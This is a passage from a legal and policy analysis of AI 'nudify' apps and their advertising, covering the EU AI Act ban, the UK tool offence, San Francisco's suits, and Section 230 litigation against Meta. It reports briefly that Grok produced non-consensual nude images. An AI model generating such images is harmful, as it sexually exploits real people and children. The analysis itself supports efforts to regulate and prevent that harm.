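The argument about speed is more mixed, because two to three months is slow for an ad but fast for a legal dispute. Meta sued CrushAI's maker in June 2025, and more than a year later there was no reported outcome. New Zealand's advertising regulator, a separate body also called the ASA, argues in *Why are there no fines to make advertisers take down the advertisement* that a power to fine would make its process slower and more legalistic. That is probably right, since a company facing a large fine would have good reason to hire lawyers and contest every point.

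Critics reply that a system that relies on voluntary compliance works worst against the companies that most need regulating. The ASA says most advertisers follow its rulings, partly to protect their reputation. But a news story about a banned ad may even bring in customers for an unknown developer selling a nudify app.

The ASA has also said that it could not consider some complaints. Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* describes examples, including one about a post by a non-UK business on a platform based outside the UK. The ASA can rule on a foreign developer's paid ad, as it did with Aurai AI, but the developer might avoid a ruling by publishing the same video as an ordinary post.

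The ASA may also find it awkward to criticise the largest platforms, because the industry funds it through a levy and the platforms cooperate by choice. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, has called for a sustainable funding model and warned the industry, including the platforms, not to take its stake in its own regulation for granted. The ASA's rulings on AI apps are all against developers, even when a platform or network had approved an ad against its own policies.

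Giving the ASA a power to fine would do little about Haikou Chengfa, since a company that ignores the ASA's letters would probably ignore a fine too, and collecting the money abroad could cost more than the fine. Platforms could agree to suspend every account belonging to an advertiser that has not answered the ASA within, say, five working days. An honest business could avoid suspension by sending an email. Platforms would also have to verify who was paying for the ads, because a dishonest advertiser could open another account.

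## Banning or suing the tool that is advertised

An advertiser that loses its account can open another and run the same ad again within minutes. Replacing the app takes longer, because the developer has to get a new version past a store's reviewers or set up a new website, and find a company willing to process payments. Shutting down a tool also stops people who never saw an ad for it from using it, such as a boy whose classmate sent him the link.

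Banning the tool also makes the ads easier to police. Every ad for a banned app promotes something unlawful, so a platform doesn't have to decide whether the picture is too sexual or the slogan demeaning. The platform still has to find out what the app does, and a law can ban a tool without making it an offence to advertise it.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make CSAM, or that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban. Lawmakers agreed on it after global outrage over non-consensual nudes that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced early in the year, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

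*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new articles, which apply to a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make such images. The second is when it is not intended to make them, but they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. The second situation can cover a general chatbot like Grok.

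The ban also covers deployers, the Act's word for those who use an AI system, but only if they use it to make such images. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI to make a classmate look naked in a photo therefore doesn't break the AI Act, although he may well commit a crime under national law.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which probably include most nudify developers, it is whichever is lower. A developer with a turnover of €3 million could be fined at most €210,000, and an order to withdraw the app would probably hurt it more.

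The ban forbids supplying or using the system, but not advertising it. However, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials, so an ad that offers to undress people is evidence against the developer.

The part of the European Union's ban about adults covers only images that show intimate parts or sexual activity. It normally does not cover an app that only puts a woman in a bikini, and some of the GatherOne ads that the Tech Transparency Project counted were for such apps. It also does not cover cartoons or images of invented adults, so most AI companion apps fall outside it. The part about CSAM does not require an identifiable person, so a companion app that generates sexual images of an invented child could violate it.

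A company can still sell a tool intended for intimate images of adults if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured, but there is no consent exception for CSAM. A box that the user ticks would hardly be enough to show consent, since the user is the person most likely to lie.

The ban is too new to have produced any decisions. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

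### The UK offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The definition covers programs, electronic files and services, so it includes websites and downloadable models as well as apps. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a fine or both. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

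Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer was supplying the tool for this use. They don't have to prove what the developer intended. The developer has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.

The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the House of Lords that the offence came from the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and from an amendment by Baroness Bertin, so it was not a response to Grok. Grok had more effect on a related law. Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create a fake intimate image of an adult or ask someone else to, but the government did not bring that offence into force until the Grok controversy, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*.

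The tool offence takes its definition of an image from that law, so it concerns images of adults. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a separate offence for AI models optimised to create CSAM. The tool offence could still protect many children, because an app that undresses adults will often work on a child's photo too. Investigators can prove what the app does by testing it on pictures of consenting adults, without risking the production of CSAM.

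The UK offence comes closer than the EU ban to covering the ads themselves, because its wording includes "offers to supply" and an ad with an install button looks very much like an offer. But English courts have sometimes read such words narrowly. In *Partridge v Crittenden* (1968), the High Court quashed the conviction of a man who had advertised wild birds, because his classified ad only invited readers to make him an offer. A prosecutor can avoid the question of whether an ad is an offer by charging the developer with supplying the app.

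Foreign developers are harder to prosecute. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers what UK nationals and companies do abroad, but does not extend to what a Hong Kong company does in Hong Kong. Prosecutors would have to argue that the company supplied the app in England when a customer there downloaded it, and then get somebody from the company into court.

An app store may qualify for an exemption for companies that store what their users upload. The exemption applies only if the company did not know that the upload was such a tool and removed it promptly once it found out. Anyone who finds a nudify app in a store therefore has good reason to report it in writing.

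### California's law, and the laws compared

A 2025 California law also covers companies that help a tool's operator. It applies to anyone who "knowingly facilitates" or "recklessly aids or abets" non-consensual deepfake pornography, and lets victims sue, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, while TechSpot reports a minimum of $25,000.

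The federal Take It Down Act covers the images but not the tools that make them. Arkansas's law is aimed more directly at the tools, since it lets the attorney general sue a developer.

| Law | Applies from | What it bans | Who is liable | Penalty | Is advertising covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2026 | Supplying or using AI to make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM | Providers and deployers | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Not directly, but an ad can prove the intended purpose |
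| UK tool offence | 29 June 2026 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply the tool | Any person or company, and directors who consent | Up to three years in prison, a fine or both | Perhaps, as an offer to supply |
| California's 2025 law | 1 January 2026 | Knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding deepfake pornography | Operators and those who help them | $25,000 per violation, as a maximum or a minimum | Only if it counts as facilitating or aiding |

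### Regulators that make a site leave the country

Before the UK had an offence covering such tools, Ofcom used the rules on pornography. On 9 May 2025 it opened an investigation into Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, and on 20 November it fined the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined nudification site operator Itai Tech GBP 50,000*. Ofcom fined it £50,000 for failing to use effective age checks and another £5,000 for not complying with a request for information.

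Itai Tech breached the rule by failing to check users' ages properly, not by letting them undress people without consent. If it had checked ages properly, Ofcom would have had no case under this rule, even if an adult had continued to upload photos of his colleagues.

Itai Tech blocked UK users shortly after the investigation opened, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the fine. The block probably achieved more than the £55,000 fine, and it came months sooner. But it protects British children only from users in Britain, and someone in another country can still upload a British child's photo.

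Australia's eSafety Commissioner got a similar result. In September 2025 the commissioner formally warned a UK-based company whose nudify services had featured in cases involving Australian school students. In November the commissioner announced that the company had withdrawn three services from Australia, though it did not have to close them elsewhere. This action addressed the main harm more directly than Ofcom's did, because it concerned the use of the services to make sexual images of children.

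### San Francisco sues the websites

On 15 August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify websites. The suit relied on existing laws against fraudulent business practices, non-consensual pornography and the sexual abuse of children, according to Fortune (2024). The sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports.

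A victim would struggle to bring such a case herself. Chiu's chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, told the newspaper that the images carry no marks linking them to the website that made them. A public official can sue over what the site offers to everyone, without matching the site to a particular image.

In June 2025 Chiu announced that 10 websites had shut down. One defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent injunction against running any such site and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The suit accused Briver of running two of the sites. If those two had average traffic for the group, they had about 25 million visits in six months, so the penalty was less than half a cent per visit. The injunction therefore matters more than the penalty, provided the owners obey it.

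Suing each operator is slow. The suit took almost ten months to produce its first judgment, and Fortune noted that it can be hard to find out who runs the services, some of which were based in Estonia and Serbia. By February 2026, Chiu had sued the operators of 22 nudify services (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Yet Indicator found 11,336 ads for nudify websites on Meta between that month and September. The suits may have kept the number lower, but they did not remove the supply.

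### The letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu turned to the companies that distribute the tools, sending letters that told Apple to remove eight apps from its store and Google to remove five. Some reports date the letters to 17 July, but TechSpot says he sent them on Thursday, which was the 16th. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

Most of the 13 apps were presented as face-swapping tools, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. According to TechSpot, Chiu accused the app stores of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography by carrying the apps, handling customers' payments and keeping a share. He thought they had probably earned millions of dollars this way.

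Focusing on payments makes it harder for the stores to argue that they only carried someone else's content, and it helps show what they knew. In August 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake pornography, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). Chiu wrote in his letters that Apple and Google had been on notice for almost a year about processing payments for illegal purchases. He also cited warnings from the Tech Transparency Project in January and April 2026.

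Apple said it had removed three of the apps, was closing their developers' accounts and was in contact about four more, InternetUA reports. Google had also removed some of the apps named in its letter, according to ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. Neither report establishes that all 13 apps were removed.

The deadline passed in mid-August with no announced settlement. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reviews the pressure on the stores up to 3 December and mentions no San Francisco lawsuit against either. Sherman would have had good reason to mention one, because she directs campaigns at UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group that has been urging attorneys general to act against the stores.

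Apple tightened its guidelines in October to ban nudify apps that pose as ordinary photo editors, though Sherman points out that its rules already prohibited them. The change makes it harder for developers to claim they misunderstood the rules, but it does not help Apple's reviewers find hidden features.

If Chiu sues, the size of the penalty will depend largely on what counts as a violation. If each app is one violation, at $25,000 apiece, Apple would owe $200,000 and Google $125,000, far less than the millions he thinks they earned. If every sale counts, 10,000 subscriptions would come to $250 million. The letters strengthen his case either way, because neither company can now say it hadn't heard about the apps he named.

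### A photo editor advertised as able to undress people

Suppose a small company sells a general photo editor that removes unwanted objects and uses AI to fill the gaps. It has a turnover of €3 million and 500,000 users, 99% of whom only use the app to tidy up holiday photos. The company then runs an Instagram ad implying that the app can undress a woman in a picture.

If the app can do what the ad implies, the EU ban applies. The company's advertising has made undressing people one of the app's intended purposes, and it doesn't matter that 99% of users never try it. The fine could reach €210,000. Even if the company withdrew the ad, the app would still be illegal if it could foreseeably produce images of people undressed and lacked adequate safeguards.

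The UK offence probably applies as well. A reasonable person who had seen the ad would think the company was supplying the app for this use, and the company would find it very hard to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the use it was advertising. In California, a prosecutor could sue the company for facilitating the images. The app store would be at risk if it knew what the app did, or was reckless about it.

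PixVideo's developer said its app couldn't undress anyone. The EU ban doesn't apply to such an app, because it covers systems that generate intimate images. California's law probably doesn't apply either, since nobody can use the app to make an illegal picture. It is unclear whether the UK offence would apply. A prosecutor could argue that the company offered the app for making intimate images, and the company would reply that an app that can't make them isn't a generator of them. The ASA could still act against the ad, because in the PixVideo ruling it judged what the ad implied.

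If an affiliate made the ad without the company's knowledge, the ad is weak evidence of what the company intended, and the result in both the EU and the UK depends mainly on the company's safeguards. Such a company should keep records of its tests and of how quickly it fixed any failures.

### Separating editors from nudify apps

A ban on only purpose-built tools would be easy to evade, because a developer could add a few filters and call its product a photo editor. A ban on every app that can make a nude image would cover a lot of ordinary software. The EU and the UK both try to avoid these extremes by looking at how a company presents its app and what it has done to prevent abuse.

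The EU ban could still affect many apps. Most of the face-swapping apps in the Cornell and Georgetown tests could make non-consensual sexual images. Some of those images may have been too mild for the ban to cover, but many of the developers will have to add safeguards or leave the market. This requirement seems reasonable, because some of the apps appear to have blocked every attempt, which suggests that small developers can add effective safeguards.

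The European Union is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. It calls them adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but it gives no number. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts to undress consenting adults in photos and the app blocks every one. The safeguards' true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If users make 100,000 such attempts a month, up to 300 could succeed. The Commission's guidelines would be much more useful if they specified how many tests a developer should run and what failure rate is acceptable.

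How a nudify app is defined affects estimates of the trade's size as well as bans. Sherman cites a Tech Transparency Project finding that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps, but she counts Grok as a nudify app. If the total includes all of Grok's revenue, much of it may have come from people who never used Grok to undress anyone in an image. A general tool can still do serious harm. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over sexualised images on Grok.

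The bans will be weakest against small foreign websites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) say in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm to women in politics occurs on these sites. They searched 200 sites for the names of the 720 members of the European Parliament. For 22 members, they found a "gateway" page that placed a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page works as an advertisement, but whoever runs it may not supply the tool and so may be outside the EU ban. Shultz and colleagues want the ban extended to these pages and duties placed on hosts, payment companies and domain registrars. An operator in a country that ignores European fines still needs somebody to host its site and process its customers' payments.

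## Holding a platform liable for the ads in the United States

Victims and state governments have reason to sue the platform that ran a nudify app's ad, because the platform is easy to find and has plenty of money, while the app's developer may be a small foreign company that does not respond to letters. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most claims over other people's content. The law has no exception for paid content.

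### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A platform loses this protection if it helped create or develop the content, even in part. Courts in California generally ask whether the platform materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, so a platform doesn't lose protection merely by hosting an ad or correcting its spelling.

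Meta's review and approval of ads is a weak argument for holding it liable, because Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect companies that review content. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. If a platform lost its protection by approving an ad, its safest policy would be to stop checking ads.

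Being paid for an ad doesn't change a platform's protection much either. The law professor Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that courts have applied Section 230 to other people's scam ads for many years, and cites two cases against Google. In one, *Goddard v. Google*, the plaintiff complained of fraudulent ads for mobile phone services. The court dismissed her suit even though Google had sold the ads and its software had suggested keywords to the advertisers.

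Payment can still be useful evidence, because invoices can show how long the platform dealt with an advertiser and how much revenue it stood to lose by banning the advertiser.

### Targeting an ad and helping to write it

On the same day in March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, reached opposite results in two suits against Meta. Both concerned ads that drew people into schemes to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks so that the organisers could sell their own shares. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the rulings.

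In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The judge dismissed their case because the scammers alone had decided to fake the endorsements, using tools that Meta offered to everyone. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's own AI tool, Advantage+ Creative, had generated some of the ads' text and images. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because, if the investors were right, Meta had created that content itself.

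Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes the resulting line between protected and unprotected conduct as technical, and places audience targeting on the protected side. In *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) thinks *Bouck* should worry many company boards.

So far it has done little to help the investors. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because a federal securities law bars state-law suits like theirs, and another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. In August, after the plaintiffs had conceded a key point, Meta again invoked Section 230 to try to end *Suddeth*, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a judge called Meta's arguments "very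 compelling" in what appears to be the same case.

The securities law would not prevent someone from suing over a nudify ad, because she hasn't bought shares. The March ruling could therefore help her more than it helped the investors, but only if Meta's tools produced the unlawful part of the ad. If the advertiser uploaded a finished video, her case would look more like *Suddeth*.

She would also need to prove what the tools did. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose likeness has appeared in thousands of scam ads, has spent years trying to prove this. He says that Meta has known about the ads since 2019 and that its tools helped create and target them, according to midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). Judge P. Casey Pitts let his case continue in 2024.

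On 10 August 2026 the same judge found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about the ads, including records of their final appearance, though he did not find that it had meant to cause harm. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that the jury must treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped to make the ad. Meta was likely to seek dismissal on immunity grounds at a hearing before the end of 2026, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026).

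The jury instruction applies only to Forrest's ads. But Meta's duty to preserve the data began when his lawyers put the company on notice, so anyone considering a suit over a nudify ad should write to Meta early and ask it to keep every version that viewers saw.

Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects targeting. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the law protects Meta when it recommends other people's content. The case concerned Facebook's alleged role in the genocide in Myanmar, and the judges were uneasy about the law's breadth, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026). In 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous video that the app had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, reasoning that the recommendation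 was TikTok's own speech. A paid ad doesn't fit either case perfectly, because the platform sells the targeting but the advertiser helps choose the audience.

People whose pictures appear in ads also have a better chance of suing the platform in the Third Circuit. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and in 2021 the court relied on it to let a television newsreader, Karen Hepp, sue Facebook over a dating ad that used her photo. Her claim rested on the right of publicity, a state-law right that lets people control the commercial use of their likeness. A girl whose photo appears in a nudify ad might bring the same claim, though she may have to show that her likeness has commercial value. The claim would probably fail in California, because the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property law.

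### The promise in Meta's terms

Facebook users who had lost money to scam ads sued Meta in 2021 in *Calise v. Meta*. They alleged that Meta courted Chinese advertisers despite knowing that many broke its rules, and told employees to ignore the violations. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but it revived the contract claims, as Courthouse News reports. The court reasoned that when a company makes a promise, it can take on a duty that does not depend on its being a publisher.

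Meta promises in its terms that it "will take appropriate action" if it learns of harmful content or conduct. In September 2025 the trial judge held that this promise could bind the company. He thought that letting scammers reopen accounts and repost ads could plausibly break it, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. In January 2026 he allowed Meta to appeal on whether its terms create an enforceable duty, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026) reports.

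On behalf of six consumer groups, Jain and Wiley argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that an ordinary reader would take "will" as a commitment. Meta replied in September that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta also says the terms warn users that it may remove what they post. The judge in *Bouck* took a similar view, so the Ninth Circuit has a disagreement to settle. The appeal was still pending after Meta's September filing.

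Even if the users win, contract law is poorly suited to most of the harm that nudify ads do. A girl with no Facebook or Instagram account has no contract with Meta, and a girl with an account must show that Meta learned of the ad and failed to act, and that this failure caused her a loss. Meta could also reword its terms for the future.

### When the ad contains CSAM

Section 230 does not protect anyone from prosecution for a federal crime. As the Tech Transparency Project points out, that includes crimes under the laws on the sexual exploitation of children. Courts have generally refused to extend this exception to victims who sue for damages.

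Federal child pornography law covers photos altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act, as well as computer-made images that look just like a real child. If the child is invented, prosecutors would have a stronger case with an obscenity charge, because the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on virtual images in 2002.

The 15-year minimum sentence that Senator Warner mentioned is for advertising that offers or seeks CSAM. The ads on Meta offered AI apps, so the more natural charge is distribution, which has a five-year minimum. Those sentences apply to people, while a company normally faces a fine of up to $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. If prosecutors proved a separate felony for each of the 332 ads that the Tech Transparency Project found, the fines could reach $166 million, which is about six hours of Meta's advertising revenue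 at the rate Jain and Wiley give for the second quarter of 2026.

Knowledge would be the hardest thing to prove. Under a 1994 Supreme Court ruling on a similar offence, the defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. A company normally knows things through its employees, so prosecutors would struggle if only software had checked the ad. They could argue that Meta was wilfully blind, but they would need to show that someone there thought the ads very probably contained CSAM and deliberately avoided finding out, not just that the review was careless or cheap.

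In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the scam ads, and the judge replied that Meta could not plead ignorance after choosing to have software review them. Goldman objects that the judge never properly considered what it means for a machine to know something. The judge was also only deciding whether a civil claim could go ahead, so his remark would be of limited use in a criminal trial.

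Prosecutors would have a better case once somebody had reported the ad. Suppose a reviewer at Meta opens a reported ad, sees that the girl is about ten and replies that the ad breaks no rules, and it keeps running. The reviewer knew what the ad showed, and a court could treat that knowledge as Meta's. If software handled the report, or if the reviewer took the girl for an adult, perhaps nobody at Meta knew that the ad showed a child. The best evidence would be Meta's internal records of how it handled the reports it rejected. The wrong labels on 113 of the removed ads could help Meta's defence, since an employee who filed an ad under adult nudity may not have noticed a child.

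A large platform that knows of apparent CSAM and wilfully doesn't report it to NCMEC commits a separate offence, punishable by a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. Knowledge would be much easier to prove for the ads that Meta itself relabelled as child exploitation. Victims may also be able to sue over a failure to report. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed two people to pursue a negligence claim against X, formerly Twitter, for being slow to report a sexual video of them as young teenagers. Section 230 did not bar the claim, because a duty to report an image doesn't require the platform to remove it.

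### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-made fakes that look authentic. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person is an adult and three if the person is a child. For images of children, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. An advertiser that puts a fake nude of a real girl in an ad for an app is trying to arouse the viewer in order to sell the app.

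The Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that mainly carries users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The request must come from the person pictured or someone acting on their behalf, so a researcher who finds the image in an ad library can't trigger the 48-hour deadline.

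An ad for a nudify app usually falls outside both parts of the Act. If the ad shows a clothed woman and promises that the app can undress anyone, it contains no intimate image, so the advertiser has not published one and nobody can use the Act to demand the ad's removal. A customer who posts an image made with the app commits the crime himself. Prosecutors could try to charge the advertiser or the platform with aiding him, but they would have to prove that the company intended to help him publish the image.

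### The senators' questions

In their letter to Meta of 18 November 2026, the senators say the Act has not resolved the problem of these ads and point to potential gaps in federal law. The U.S. Senate letter contains eight groups of questions, which they want answered by 9 December. Besides asking about the ads containing CSAM, they want to know:

- how many nudify ads Meta rejected, removed or restricted in each year from 2022 to 2026, and how many of these actions it took without an outside report
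- whether its reviewers check features that appear only after installation, sit behind a paywall or load from a remote server
- when it learned that some apps showed their sexual features to people who arrived from its ads
- how many of the 84,000 ads that AI Forensics counted it had already identified, and how the network kept going after Meta banned KeLing
- what it has shared through Lantern, who runs the advertising networks, and how often they return after a ban

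The question about when Meta learned of the hidden features could matter most in court, because an answer that gives a date would help later plaintiffs prove that Meta knew about them. Meta's lawyers presumably know this, and the letter is not a subpoena, so Meta can give vague answers.

The senators accuse Meta of profiting from the ads but do not ask how much it earned from them or how many people saw them. Meta could answer their first question with a single figure that combines ads it rejected in advance and ads it removed later, so the senators should ask for separate figures.

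### State lawsuits and the settlement

In March 2026 New Mexico won a case against Meta under the state's consumer-protection law. A jury found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platforms and failed to adequately prevent child sexual exploitation, and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to PYMNTS (2026).

A state can avoid much of Section 230 by suing over what Meta told the public. In July a federal judge ruled that four states could present evidence that Meta made false statements about its moderation, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026) reports. For nudify ads, this argument depends on Meta's exact words. Meta's statement that it bans the ads is true, even though it enforces the ban badly. A state could much more easily disprove a promise to remove every such ad Meta knows about.

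The trial in that case began on 18 August, and eight days later 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which include default time limits for teenagers, better age checks and an independent auditor. None of them mentions ads, though better age checks could keep some ads for adult products away from children who gave a false age. Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, but the announcement doesn't specify whether this includes reports about ads.

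The settlement also prohibits Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. This is probably the most useful term against nudify ads, because a state could cite it if Meta exaggerated how well it blocks them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the deal does not go as far as what his state had already secured.

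In May 2026 Santa Clara County sued Meta over scam ads, alleging that internal "revenue guardrails" limited how hard the company policed fraudulent advertisers. The county is seeking a court order to stop some of Meta's ad practices, refunds for consumers and civil penalties, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The Consumer Federation of America had sued Meta over scam ads in Washington, D.C., in April, and was still disputing the company's reliance on Section 230 in July, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). If the county can prove that Meta capped enforcement to protect revenue, other governments could make the same argument about nudify ads.

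California's law against knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding deepfake pornography fits these ads better than any other state law. A platform that brings customers to a nudify app, takes the developer's money and has received a written warning looks a lot like it is facilitating the service. But Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, and its exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. Meta would argue that California was punishing it for publishing someone else's ad. The state's best reply is that it objects to the business relationship, which Meta could end by closing the advertiser's account.

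### One nudify ad under each route

Suppose Instagram shows an ad for an app, with a photo of a clothed woman and the words "Undress anyone". The advertiser made the whole ad and Meta's software approved it. A researcher reports the ad, and Meta replies that the ad breaks no rules. A week later, a 16-year-old boy taps the ad and uses the app on a classmate's photo.

| Route | Who could use it | Main difficulty | Likely result |
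|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The classmate | Section 230, since the advertiser made the ad | Fails |
| Breach of contract | The classmate, if she has an account | Whether Meta's terms contain a binding promise, and whether breaking it caused her loss | Depends partly on *Calise* |
| Federal CSAM charge | Federal prosecutors | The ad contains no CSAM | Fails against Meta for running the ad |
| Take It Down Act | The Federal Trade Commission | The ad contains no intimate image | Fails |
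| Consumer protection | A state attorney general | Finding a false statement by Meta about such ads | Possible |
| California's deepfake law | The classmate or a public prosecutor | Proving knowledge or recklessness, and Section 230 | Uncertain, but stronger because of the report |

If Meta's AI tool had written "Undress anyone", the classmate's negligence claim might survive Section 230 under the reasoning in *Bouck*. She would still have to show that Meta owed her a duty of care and that the boy would not have made the image without the ad. If the ad had contained an AI-made sexual image of a real girl, prosecutors could consider charging Meta, and the girl could demand that Meta remove the ad within 48 hours. The Act would give the classmate no claim over the ad, though she could ask a platform to remove the image of her if the boy posted it there.

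### The case against wider liability

The strongest objection to liability is that platforms would remove many lawful ads. Suppose a platform earns $15 from a typical ad for a photo editor, one such ad in 1,000 secretly promotes a nudify app, and each of those costs the platform $100,000 in damages. Expected damages would then average $100 per ad, so the platform would have reason to refuse every ad for a photo editor. It might also refuse a charity's ads warning teenagers about nudify apps, because software could easily mistake the warnings for promotion.

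The Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1959, when it overturned the conviction of a bookseller who had stocked an obscene book, possibly without knowing it was obscene. The Court reasoned that if booksellers could be punished for books they didn't know were obscene, they would stock only those they had been able to inspect.

Making platforms liable only for ads they knowingly keep running would avoid most of this problem. In the example, the platform could accept ads for photo editors and would be liable only if it ignored a credible report. Some reports would be malicious. A developer could report an ad for a rival's legitimate app, and a cautious platform might remove it. Requiring people who report ads to identify themselves and explain what the app does would deter some malicious reports, and advertisers should be able to appeal removals.

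On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services will have to fight long, costly lawsuits that Meta can afford. A forum that earns $50,000 a year from ads could not survive a case that costs $200,000 to defend, even if it was certain to win.

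In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomes the ruling as a setback for the technology giants. The companies must now wait for the trial court to finish before appealing. Delay harms plaintiffs too. In *Calise*, the parties are still arguing after five years about whether Meta made a promise.

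A law limited to paid ads would spare most small forums, because many of them let an ad network fill their ad space and never deal with the advertiser. The law could place the duty on the company that sold the ad. It would not cover ordinary users' posts, where liability poses the greatest danger to free speech.

Platforms might also claim that an ad is their own protected speech once their AI has helped to write it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that a platform that loses Section 230 protection in this way should gain First Amendment protection, though the law firm notes that an August 2026 ruling casts doubt on whether courts will accept this argument. Even if they did, the worst ads would remain unprotected, because the First Amendment does not cover sexual images of real children or ads that propose an illegal transaction. It is less clear whether an ad for a nudify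 app proposes an illegal transaction, because federal law bans publishing the images but not selling the tool. Congress could remove that doubt by banning the sale of tools designed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

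## Holding a platform liable for the ads in the European Union and the United Kingdom

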